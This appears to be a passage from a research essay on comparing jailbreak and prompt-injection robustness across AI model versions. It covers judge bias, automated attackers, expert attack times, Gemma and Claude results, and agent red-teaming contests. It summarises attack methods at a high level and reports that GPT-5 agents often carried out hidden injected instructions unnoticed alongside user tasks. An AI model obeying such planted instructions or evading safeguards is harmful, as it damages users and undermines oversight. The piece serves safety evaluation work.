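Companies that sell protection for AI systems benefit from alarming results, and a jailbreak within a day of a famous launch is good publicity for them. OpenAI benefits from reassuring results. Both could still have reported their own tests accurately, since the tests differed in the attacks, the system prompt and the scoring.

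### How scoring can create a trend

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, and each must estimate it accurately. Rerunning identical prompts goes a long way towards meeting the first condition. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that their diagnosis doesn't measure how much evidence is lost when a comparison falls short, but one of their formulas helps with part of that. If a judge model catches a share *t* of real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of failures, then on average

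measured rate = *t* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a judge correctly flags a fraction *t* of successes and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of failures, and both rates are the same for both versions. The measured difference between the versions is then (*t* − *f*) times the true difference. If *t* is 90% and *f* is 10%, a real improvement of 20 percentage points is measured as 16, which understates the change but gets its direction right.

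This no longer holds if the judge makes different mistakes on the two versions. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time on both, and the judge catches 90% of the successes. The old version refuses in one line, so the judge wrongly flags only 2% of the failed attacks. The new one writes long, cautious answers, and the judge wrongly flags 12%. The measured rates are then 10.8% and 19.8%, so the new version seems almost twice as easy to break. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case of such uneven errors, in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual but safe replies for harmful ones.

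A researcher can correct for this by having people label a sample of each version's replies, estimating *t* and *f* separately for each, and solving for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (*t* − *f*)

In the example, this gives 10% for both versions. The labels have to come from both, because a judge may not be equally accurate on each.

The scale of the problem is clear from 330 replies that Huang and colleagues labelled by hand. All came from one model, GPT-4o-mini, and the team had removed obvious refusals to make the test difficult. People judged 73 of the replies to be complete answers to the harmful question. The team then scored the set with its own method, JailMeter, and with methods from earlier work, including the benchmarks HarmBench and StrongREJECT and Chu and colleagues' study. Their published accuracy figures imply these success rates:

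| Scoring method | Share of replies it would count as successes |
|---|---|
| People | 22% |
| JailMeter | 22% |
| HarmBench | 34% |
| StrongREJECT | about 8% |
| Chu and colleagues | 92% |

Anyone who scored an old version with StrongREJECT and a new one with Chu and colleagues' method could report a disastrous decline in safety even if both versions gave identical replies. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to which method to trust. One of the other methods agreed with the human labels 78% of the time without identifying a single successful attack, because most of the attacks had failed.

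JailMeter has an advantage here because the labels use its definition of success. Chu and colleagues count some replies as successes that Huang and colleagues would call incomplete. Chu and colleagues had checked their own method against people on 640 randomly chosen replies and found 95% agreement, while Huang and colleagues measured the same method's accuracy at 29%. The two checks used different judge models, and the first presumably included many easy refusals. A judge's accuracy depends on the replies it scores, and those change from one version of a model to the next.

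Upgrading the judge can also make its verdicts less accurate. When Huang and colleagues ran StrongREJECT's method with the much more capable GPT-5.1 as judge, it identified none of the real successes. Chu and colleagues' method was more accurate with the older GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4o-mini. Huang and colleagues think a more capable judge applies a strict or lenient rule more thoroughly, and so exaggerates whatever bias the rule has. A team that replaced its judge between two model releases could mistake the new judge's strictness for better safeguards.

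A poor list of questions can make a test misleading even if every answer is judged correctly. Suppose that half the questions in a test are dangerous and half are only touchy, like many of those about politics. The old version answers 10% of the dangerous questions and 60% of the touchy ones, or 35% overall. The new version answers 2% and 90%, or 46% overall. It answers one-fifth as many dangerous questions as the old version, yet its overall rate looks worse. Reporting the results for each subject separately would fix this.

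Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often cannot correct such problems afterwards unless they kept very detailed records. Saved replies are especially useful for comparing versions. If the definition of success changes or a better judge appears, the team can rescore the old model's replies, even after the company has withdrawn the model.

Fixed tests also become less informative as models improve. By August 2025, OpenAI's models handled its standard set of forbidden requests so easily that the company said the test no longer gave a useful signal and planned to stop publishing the results. When a test is replaced, new results can't be compared with earlier ones unless someone runs both tests on the same models, as OpenAI did for GPT-5 and its predecessors. Static jailbreaks are also becoming less informative on the best-protected products. None of the 30 public techniques that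 Anthropic's partner tried on Claude Fable 5 worked, so rerunning them on a later version could reveal a decline but not an improvement.

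## Attackers that adapt to each version

Adaptive attacks remain informative after a developer has blocked every published prompt, because the attacker writes new ones. Researchers record how often the attacker succeeds within a fixed budget, or how much effort the first success takes. They can use either number to estimate how much effort someone planning serious misuse would need to defeat the safeguards.

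Because the prompts now differ between versions, a fair comparison has to use the same attacker effort and skill, harmful requests and scoring rule for each version.

Unequal effort can hide a large improvement. Suppose an expert's chance of finding a jailbreak stays the same from hour to hour, and finding one takes an average of two hours for the old version and eight for the new one. In a four-hour session, the expert has an 86% chance of breaking the old version and a 39% chance of breaking the new one. With sixteen hours, the expert's chance of breaking the new version is also 86%.

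Attackers' skill is harder to hold fixed, because people who have just spent a week attacking the old version know more when they start on the new one. Many researchers therefore use a language model as the attacker, since it doesn't learn between tests and can be reused a year later. But by then real attackers will have better models to help them, so the old attacker may make the new version look harder to attack than it is. A newer attacker is more realistic, but using it only on the new version would mix the effect of the better attacker with the effect of changes to the model being tested. Running both attackers against both versions would separate the two effects, but it takes twice as many tests.

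### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures effort in hours of expert time. In the results Davies described, a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took ten minutes on one leading system and seven hours on a later one, both released between 2024 and 2025. The public attack was enough for the earlier system, but the expert had to develop a new jailbreak for the later one.

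The later system was clearly harder to break, and the institute expects a novice would take far longer than its experts did. Still, the ratio of about 40 compares just two systems. The institute did not name them or say that one company made both, so the figure doesn't measure progress between versions of one product.

The 10-minute figure also depended on someone else having already published an attack on the earlier system. Otherwise, the expert might have spent hours finding one, and the ratio would have been much smaller. A published jailbreak is a real weakness, but whether one exists depends partly on what outsiders happened to discover and share.

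Luck could matter too, because each system has only one recorded time. If an expert is equally likely to succeed in any minute, the observed ratio of 42 to 1 gives a 95% confidence interval for the true ratio of about 1.1 to about 1,600. Skilled work is presumably less random than that, which would narrow the range. Davies called attack time a "pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones.

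Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress. The attackers who needed seven hours were therefore probably more skilled than those who had needed 10 minutes, so the comparison probably understates the improvement.

Other comparisons by the same team put the six-month change in proportion:

| What differs between the tests | Shorter time | Longer time |
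|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Company, both systems recent | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Subject, same system | about 10 minutes for other harmful topics | about 5 hours for biological misuse |

A user could lose most of the improvement by moving from a well-defended company's old model to a careless company's new one, or by asking about a different subject. The institute found that, even within one subject, some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

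Attackers broke through the safeguards of open-weight models about as quickly as those of the least protected closed models, and developers can't patch copies that other people are running. The institute reported much less progress on open-weight models. It attributed most of the progress on closed models to companies' work on safeguards, and found little sign that greater capability was responsible.

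The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. With the jailbreak, the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. An attacker therefore has to spend the seven hours only once. If the attacker shares the method, the next person may need only minutes to jailbreak the system, as the institute's expert did with the earlier one, until the developer blocks the method. Expert time doesn't measure how quickly a company notices and patches a jailbreak, which may matter as much as how long the jailbreak took to find.

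### Three Claude models under automated attack

Expert time is expensive, so human red-teamers can cover only a few systems and subjects. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used an automated attacker to cover far more ground. The study took 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and attacked Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. An open-weight model with its refusals removed wrote the attacks, which were of four types:

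- In a tree search, the attacker writes several versions of a request, keeps the most promising and develops those further.
- In iterative rewriting, it revises one prompt after each refusal.
- In one-shot persuasion, it recasts the request as a persuasive appeal, without seeing any reply first.
- Static disguises apply a fixed encoding, template or role to the request.

A fast scoring model flagged possible successes during the attack. Five judge models from five companies then reviewed each flagged reply, and an attack counted as a success only if at least four of them rated the reply harmful.

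| Success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Iterative rewriting | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial test) | not run |
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

Only tree search and persuasion covered all the requests on all three models, so the combined row is the fairest comparison. By that measure, robustness improved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, a model from a more capable class, and then got worse in a point release.

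The static disguises succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5, out of 46,956 attempts on each. A hobbyist using saved templates would probably have concluded that both models were unbreakable. Tree search succeeded 50 times as often as the disguises on Opus 4.8, and more than 100 times as often on Fable 5.

Persuasion doesn't adapt to the model either, since the attacker writes one appeal and sends it. Yet it worked almost as often as a full tree search against Fable 5.1, and about half of the successful tree searches on both Fable models succeeded at the first step. Much of the advantage these attacks have over static disguises may therefore come from writing something new for each request, and feedback may add less than expected.

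Casual testers could also mistake a successful attack for a failed one. Franco read a random sample of the persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1 that all five judges had counted as successful. In roughly a fifth of them, the reply opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful content, so someone who read only the first line would record a refusal.

The ranking partly depends on how many of the five judges must agree. Fable 5 did best at every threshold. Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Fable 5.1 when one judge was enough (10.4% against 9.9%), but Fable 5.1 did about three times worse than Opus 4.8 when all five had to agree (4.1% against 1.4%). One judge confirmed only 20% of the flagged replies, while the others confirmed 58% to 67%, so a unanimous verdict mostly reflects that judge's standard.

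### Subjects that moved in opposite directions

The combined rates average over subjects on which the models changed very differently. Franco's counts give these rates for tree search and persuasion together:

| Subject | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Crime and economic harm | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
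| Information and politics | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |

Fable 5.1 was the least robust model overall, but it was far more robust than Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity and child safety. A test on only those two subjects would have ranked it well ahead of Opus 4.8. The overall rate depends on how many requests Franco's list happened to contain on each subject, and the narrower subcategories ranged from 28 to 599 requests.

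Results in those subcategories differ even more. Attacks asking for help with exploiting software flaws succeeded 21.9% of the time on Opus 4.8 and never on either Fable model. Misinformation attacks succeeded most often on Fable 5, at 21.7%. Attacks about psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time on Fable 5.1, the highest rate for any model in any subcategory.

Fable 5.1's largest losses were on subjects that Fable's dedicated classifiers don't cover, such as fraud and manipulation. This would fit the UK institute's view that safeguards are strong where companies invest in them. The pattern is only suggestive, because Franco did not set out to test all the protections around the product.

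Even within one subject, a new version can resist one kind of attack better and another worse. On child safety, the success rate of tree search nearly halved between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, from 10.2% to 5.5%, while the number of successes by persuasion on the same requests rose from one to 34. The combined rate hardly changed, so neither shift is visible in the total.

### Refusing more and resisting better

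The three models also differed in how often they replied at all. Franco counted any reply that contained text, including a written refusal, and then recalculated the success rates for those replies alone:

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that got a reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search: success when there was a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion: success when there was a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

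Under tree search attacks, Fable 5 was broken less often than Opus 4.8 mainly because it more often returned nothing. Empty responses don't explain the differences under persuasion attacks, so Fable 5 seems to have actually been better at resisting those.

The tree-search improvement still counts, because a blank reply to a request for help with a crime means the safeguard has worked. The adjusted figures, which cover only requests that got a reply, can also mislead. If a model returned nothing for 999 harmful requests and complied with the thousandth, the attack's success rate would be 0.1% over all requests but 100% over those that got a reply. The adjustment also compares the models on different requests, since each left a different set unanswered.

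The adjusted figures are more useful for judging how durable an improvement is. A developer can raise or lower a model's rate of blank replies in an afternoon, and customers who get blank replies to harmless questions will demand fewer of them. Franco's list contained only harmful requests, so it can't show how many harmless ones Fable 5 would have left unanswered. If that number was large, the company had a strong commercial reason to give up some of the measured robustness in the next release.

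The blank replies also make it unclear what an ordinary user would have encountered. The product performs much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because it passes flagged requests to that model, according to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5. But in Franco's tests, attacks seeking cybersecurity help succeeded about 30 times as often on Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5, which suggests that flagged requests were not being passed on. An attacker using Anthropic's own app might therefore have reached Opus 4.8 and succeeded more often than the Fable 5 figures imply, although the help would have come from a less capable model.

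### A new attacker for the newest model

Franco tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in one round, then tested Fable 5.1 some months later using a better attacking model that had since become available. Franco therefore measured the fall from 5.76% to 2.72% with a single attacker, but the later rise to 8.19% reflects a change in both the attacker and the model being tested.

Franco argues that the new attacker can't explain the whole increase, because a stronger attacker should do better with every type of attack, and the gap was huge for persuasion but modest for tree search. But an attacker that writes better might produce this pattern. Persuasion gets only one try, so it depends more on the quality of the writing than tree search, which can recover from a poor first draft.

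Franco also points out that a stronger attacker should not make a model look safer, yet tree search succeeded less often on child safety. But the scoring model that steered the search had also changed, and in the later round the attacking model scored its own attempts. The judges confirmed 94% of the tree-search successes it flagged on Fable 5.1, compared with 60% of those the earlier scorer had flagged on Fable 5. The new scorer may have been stricter and passed over borderline successes that the old one would have sent to the judges.

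The last argument is that the two attackers are similar, with 32 billion and 27 billion parameters and a common lineage. But size is a poor guide to skill across model generations, and Franco switched attackers because the old one was no longer the strongest available.

Franco considers the direction of the change defensible but its size uncertain. That seems about right for persuasion, where successes rose from 33 to 597, because the new attacker would have to be extraordinarily better to account for the whole increase. For tree search, even the direction is open to doubt. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer model would resolve most of this uncertainty, but nobody has done it.

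In July and August 2026, Poireault and Constantin reported changes to Fable 5's safeguards. If those safeguards affected Franco's tests, a rerun would need the original safeguard settings, which an outside researcher can't restore.

### Four generations of Gemma

Anyone can download an old version of an open-weight model and test it unchanged. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) ran the same automated attack on four generations of Gemma, Google's open-weight model family.

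The attack imitates evolution, starting from 400 harmful requests in a public benchmark and combining them with strategies and disguises. A small judge model scores the replies, and the program keeps the best attack for each combination of strategy, disguise and subject. It then varies those attacks and tries again, for 200 rounds of 50 attempts. Mitra repeated the process three times on each model with different random seeds. The reported success rate is the share of the attacks kept that work, so it isn't comparable with Franco's rates.

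| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 9 billion | 12 billion | 31 billion |
| Original requests, no search | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| After the search, average of three runs | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Standard deviation of the three runs | 3.7 | 10.6 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Replies that were not refusals | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |

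Gemma 3 was the easiest to break and Gemma 4 the hardest. A forecaster who had seen only the first two generations would have expected little change in the third, but robustness fell sharply. Extrapolating from that decline would then have wrongly predicted that Gemma 4 would be even easier to break.

All three runs on Gemma 3 gave higher rates than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. But with only three runs per model, even results that don't overlap at all can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those are as extreme as the split Mitra observed, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 0.10. The first version of the paper reported *p*-values of about 0.03, which Mitra later traced to a programming error and withdrew.

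Mitra also corrected the scoring rule. The first version counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, while the revision of November 2026 also requires the judge to find the reply harmful. The old rule had overstated success by a factor of two to three. The order of the generations stayed the same, but some other results changed a lot. For example, attacks involving copyright had appeared to succeed 100% of the time on every generation, but the new rule put their success rate between 16% and 34%.

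Changes by subject were again much larger than changes in the total. Attacks about cybercrime succeeded 70%, 47% and 83% of the time on the first three generations, but only 2% of the time on Gemma 4. For misinformation, the four rates were 7%, 17%, 80% and 53%. Someone who always asks about malware would therefore find Gemma 4 much safer than earlier generations, while someone who always asks for fake news would find it much less safe than Gemma 2.

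The search rewards whatever the small judge scores as a success, so it may collect the judge's mistakes along with the models' weaknesses. A larger judge reviewed 46 replies that the small one had labeled harmful and gave 34 of them the same label. The original requests are a useful check because the search did not select them. They show the same order, and the gap between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 is about three standard errors on 400 requests. This result comes from a static benchmark, which contradicts Mitra's claim that static benchmarks would miss the uneven path entirely.

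Another part of the study shows more clearly what static tests can miss. Mitra saved the attacks that had evolved against each generation and replayed them on the others. The replayed attacks produced harmful replies only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time, with a range of 4.5% to 6.7% on Gemma 3.

A hobbyist who built a collection of attacks on Gemma 2 would have found that 19% of them worked. The hobbyist would then have rerun the collection on Gemma 3, seen the rate fall to around 5%, and announced that Google had made its model much safer. But a fresh search for attacks on Gemma 3 succeeded 34% of the time, so the hobbyist would have been wrong about the direction of change.

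The old scoring rule would have hidden this as well. It would have made old attacks seem to carry over fairly well to Gemma 3, because 44% to 46% of the replies to replayed attacks were not refusals, even though most of those replies contained nothing harmful.

Mitra's main guess about Gemma 3 is that adding image input disrupted its safety training, since it was the first Gemma able to process images. Gemma 4 can also process them and was the most robust of the four, so image input alone doesn't make a model vulnerable. A different mix of training data, a change in the training method or greater capability could also explain the result, and nobody outside Google has the records needed to choose between these explanations.

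### A public challenge with common rules

Hobbyists can produce good evidence too if someone gives them the same target, the same questions and the same definition of success. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public challenge that nearly met these conditions. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers that screened the user's messages and the model's replies. Anthropic had trained the classifiers on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content.

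For a week in February 2025, anyone could try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. An automatic grader compared each answer with one from a model that had no safeguards. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who held more than 300,000 conversations over a combined total of about 3,700 hours.

Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had found a borderline one, because it involved feeding the model parts of an answer. The other two used methods that didn't meet the definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

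The number of successes depends heavily on the definition of success. There was one by the strictest definition, while four people got all eight answers by some means. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question, which is also its total number of participants, so Anthropic probably counted as participants only people who passed at least one question. Willison had objected to how an earlier test defined success, arguing that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions still reveals a worrying gap. He has a point, although somebody trying to make a chemical weapon would need answers to a long series of questions, not just the easiest.

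In that earlier test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. Comparing the two tests doesn't establish that the safeguards got weaker, because at a rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, 3,000 hours would produce none about 44% of the time. The tests also differed in other ways. The earlier one had ten questions, and the prototype refused so many harmless requests that Anthropic considered it impractical to release.

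Hours of testing are also hard to compare when different people do the testing. Thousands of hours of public effort produced one universal jailbreak, while an expert at the UK institute found one in about seven hours on a system that may or may not have had similar protection. A company that advertises how many hours its model withstood should also say who did the testing.

Anthropic listed two ways its challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and patched the weaknesses they found. Leaving the classifiers unchanged weakened the defence but made the challenge a better measurement.

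The grader had small faults. It sometimes refused to grade an answer, most often on one question, and Anthropic estimated that rerunning all the gradings would have changed 0.26% of them.

Anthropic also measured the classifiers' effect separately. In a test of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers, and 4.4% succeeded with an improved set. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The model was the same in both cases, so a user could have seen a nearly twentyfold improvement without a new model generation.

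A challenge like this could compare versions directly if the organiser randomly assigned participants to the old system or the new one, without telling them which. The two groups would then have a similar mix of skill and persistence. The $10,000 and $20,000 prizes should also be in place from the start. Anthropic announced them on the third day, so it's hard to know how much of the late success was due to the money and how much to practice.

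### Fewer blocks in the newest releases

Much of the available version-to-version evidence for the newest models concerns how often their safeguards trigger. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, although the classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks than its predecessor. It had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the highest grade on its scale.

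That is consistent with Franco's 1,282 successful attacks on the same model. Franco counted any harmful reply, on subjects from insults to fraud, and the attacks rarely worked on cybersecurity. A model can become easier to use for a scam while remaining just as hard to use for a serious cyberattack.

Fable 5.2 followed in November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early testing across Anthropic's products showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

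Both statements can be true, because most people who trigger a classifier probably have harmless purposes. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 requests blocked by Fable 5.1 were harmless and 50 were dangerous. Fable 5.2 would block 450 of the same requests. If those were 400 harmless requests and all 50 dangerous ones, the new classifiers would be a pure improvement. If they were 440 harmless requests and ten dangerous ones, the new classifiers would let through 40 of the 50 dangerous requests that Fable 5.1 blocked. Only an attack test on both versions could distinguish these cases, because the number of blocks is the same in each.

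An ordinary user will notice the drop in blocks long before any change in robustness. Some will call Fable 5.2 less safe because it answers more, and others will call it better behaved because it blocks fewer of their requests. Pogorelec also reports that blocked biology questions now go to Opus 5, whereas blocked requests went to Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 launched. A tester who compares the two Fable versions' cautious answers about pathogens may therefore be comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5.

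The attack results for the newest OpenAI and Google models in Gray Swan's tracker compare the two companies' products in the same month. To tell whether either company's safeguards are improving, a forecaster would need the same attackers to spend the same effort on each model's predecessor.

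## Whether robustness rises with capability

If capability itself made models harder to break, robustness would be much easier to forecast. AI companies have raised capability year after year and plainly intend to continue, so robustness would rise too, whatever they decided about classifiers or safety staff.

People who say that better models are harder to break may mean any of three things:

- Newer models are more robust than older ones.
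- Larger models are more robust than smaller ones.
- Capability itself makes a model more robust.

If a company adds a better classifier to every release, its models will become more robust even if capability has no effect on robustness. Forecasters can expect robustness to rise without further work on safeguards only if greater capability itself makes models more robust. Size is also not a reliable measure of capability, since better training data can make a small new model more capable than a large old one.

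### Why capability could help either side

To refuse a disguised request, a model has to work out what the person really wants and recognize that its rules forbid it. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, expect more capable models to do both better. Suppose someone asks for a scene in which one forger teaches another the trade. A weak model may treat this as fiction, while a stronger one may notice that the scene would work as a manual. The optimists of late 2025 used similar reasoning when they predicted that jailbreaks would fade.

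But a more capable model can also understand attacks that a weaker one wouldn't. Huang and colleagues saw jailbreaks fail on small models that couldn't follow the instructions. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that attacks which fill a prompt with examples of bad behaviour often work better on larger models with longer context windows.

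Greater ability also makes a successful attack more damaging. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested 19 models as agents using prompt injection, which means hiding malicious instructions in material the agent reads, such as a file or a program's output. A judge model decided whether the hidden instructions had influenced the agent, and an automatic check looked for concrete damage, such as a stolen file:

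| | Judge: agent influenced | Check: concrete damage | User's task finished despite the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | 16.2% | 13.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.8% | 7.5% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 94.3% |

The hidden instructions influenced the small Llama model slightly more often than GPT-5, but GPT-5 did concrete damage more often. GPT-5 tended to carry out the instructions as part of the job, alongside the real work, so its user would usually have seen a finished task and no sign of trouble. The two scores are only a rough guide to competence, because they can disagree in either direction. For GPT-5.4, the automatic check found more damage than the judge did.

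Some weak models look robust because they can't do what the attacker wants. They could become easier to exploit as they improve, even if still better models eventually learn to recognise the attack.

### The agent competition

The best-known evidence on whether more capable models are more robust comes from a contest that Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 simulated jobs, each with rules the agent had to follow. In one, the agent was a medical clerk forbidden to discuss one patient's records with another. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models from eight developers, without knowing which model was which. An attack succeeded if it got the agent to break a specified rule. Automated judges scored the attacks, and experts from the UK institute and its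 American counterpart handled appeals.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly. Hidden instructions worked in 27.1% of the sessions that used them, and direct requests worked in 5.7%.

The organisers then chose 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. The models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of jobs with one attack per job, and most models broke them in nearly all jobs with ten attacks per job.

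The institute compared the average success rate of these attacks on each model with the model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It reported an R² of 0.097, which means that a straight-line relationship with GPQA score accounts for about 10% of the variation in attack success rates. This corresponds to a correlation of about −0.31, with attacks succeeding somewhat less often on more capable models.

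Differences in GPQA scores account for about a tenth of the variance in attack success. Knowing a model's score would reduce the typical error in predicting its attack success rate by only about 5%. If both quantities followed bell curves, the more capable of two randomly chosen models would be the more robust one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Some pairs of models fit the trend badly. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were similarly capable but differed a lot in robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, without a matching gain in robustness. The organisers also found limited progress when they plotted robustness against release date.

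With so few models, however, the true correlation is very uncertain. If the comparison covers all 19, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.67 to +0.17. The data don't rule out either a fairly strong protective effect or no effect. The institute said only that it had not yet seen strong evidence that more capable systems resist attacks better.

### Later contests and similar correlations

Gray Swan has since repeated the contest with newer models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a round in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. All the attacks used hidden instructions. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and left it out of its reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5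 Pro. The correlation between attack success rate and GPQA score was again −0.31, which is not statistically significant with 13 models.

INFUSE gives a correlation of −0.28 between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Pooling the three results as if they were independent gives a correlation of about −0.30, with a confidence interval from −0.55 to almost exactly zero. The results aren't fully independent, because they share several developers and some models.

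The INFUSE plot leaves out GPT-5, a capable model that attackers often exploited, and includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose very low rate of 3.2% came from a spending cap that cut its runs short. Both choices probably make capability look more protective than it was. The plot also leaves out GPT-5.4, and including it would make capability look more protective.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan ran further rounds up to August 2026. These could become a valuable record, but Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios for each round. A lower success rate in a later round could therefore mean only that the scenarios were harder.

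### What a comparison across companies can hide

All these correlations are cross-sectional. They compare different companies' models over a short period and don't follow one company's models over time. Such a correlation can even have the opposite sign from the trend within each company. Suppose a careful company's three models score 60, 70 and 80 on GPQA, and attacks on them succeed 4%, 3% and 2% of the time. A careless company's models score 70, 80 and 90, and attacks on them succeed 10%, 9% and 8% of the time. Each company's models become more robust as they become more capable. But across all six models, the correlation between capability and attack success is +0.28, so capability appears to make models slightly easier to attack.

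In the follow-up contest, Anthropic's more capable models did prove more robust. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on Haiku 4.5, the smallest, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was also both more capable and more robust than Nova 1 Premier. Differences between companies were much larger. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training matter more to its robustness than its capability does.

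In other families, more capable models are not consistently more robust. In the INFUSE tests, attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time on GPT-5-Nano, 26.3% on the much more capable GPT-5 and 12.6% on the later GPT-5.4. Among open-weight models, the larger Llama and Gemma models did better than the smaller ones, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did worse than the 14-billion-parameter one.

Robustness rose between two of Google's top models and fell between two of its cheaper ones. When Gray Swan replayed 2,679 successful attacks from its follow-up contest, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison favours the newer model a little because some of the attacks came from people attacking 2.5 Pro, but these made up at most 14% of the set and can't account for the whole difference. In INFUSE, the attack success rate rose from 17.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 41.9%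 on a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Whether someone expected Google's next release to be more or less robust could therefore depend on which of these two tiers they had followed.

GPQA is also a strange measure for this purpose. It tests knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology, while an agent under attack needs to notice instructions planted in an email. A test of that skill might predict robustness much better.

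### Investment as the cause

The UK AI Security Institute thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money developers put into building, testing and deploying them. The 40-fold increase it measured in expert attack time came after several companies added new layers of protection. The large gap in attack time between biological misuse and other subjects on a single model also supports this view, because the model's general capability was the same for both. Targeted investment is the obvious cause of the gap, although the institute adds that subjects with few harmless uses are easier to block without inconveniencing customers.

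Experiments that change the safeguards but not the model provide better evidence. Adding Anthropic's classifiers, for example, made Claude 3.5 Sonnet far harder to jailbreak. INFUSE tested several simpler defences on five models, using attacks and tasks that had produced especially high attack success rates. Adding a few lines telling the agent not to obey instructions it found in its materials cut the average rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, a bigger difference than most of those between model generations in the same study.

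Effort spent on defenses can also achieve little. Two ready-made guard models, which screen text for harmful content, still let about 44% of those attacks succeed. Paraphrasing the material before the agent read it made two of the five models slightly easier to attack. In Gray Swan's follow-up contest, open-weight models were generally less robust as a group, and that group included Meta's SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection.

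Outsiders can't test the investment explanation directly, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on safeguards. Panfilov and colleagues suggest measuring investment by the computing power a company devotes to safety training, but could not get the figures. Investment could also explain the weak correlation between robustness and capability. The companies that can afford to train the most capable models can usually afford the best safeguards, so robustness and capability would tend to rise together even if neither affected the other.

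### Size with the training held fixed

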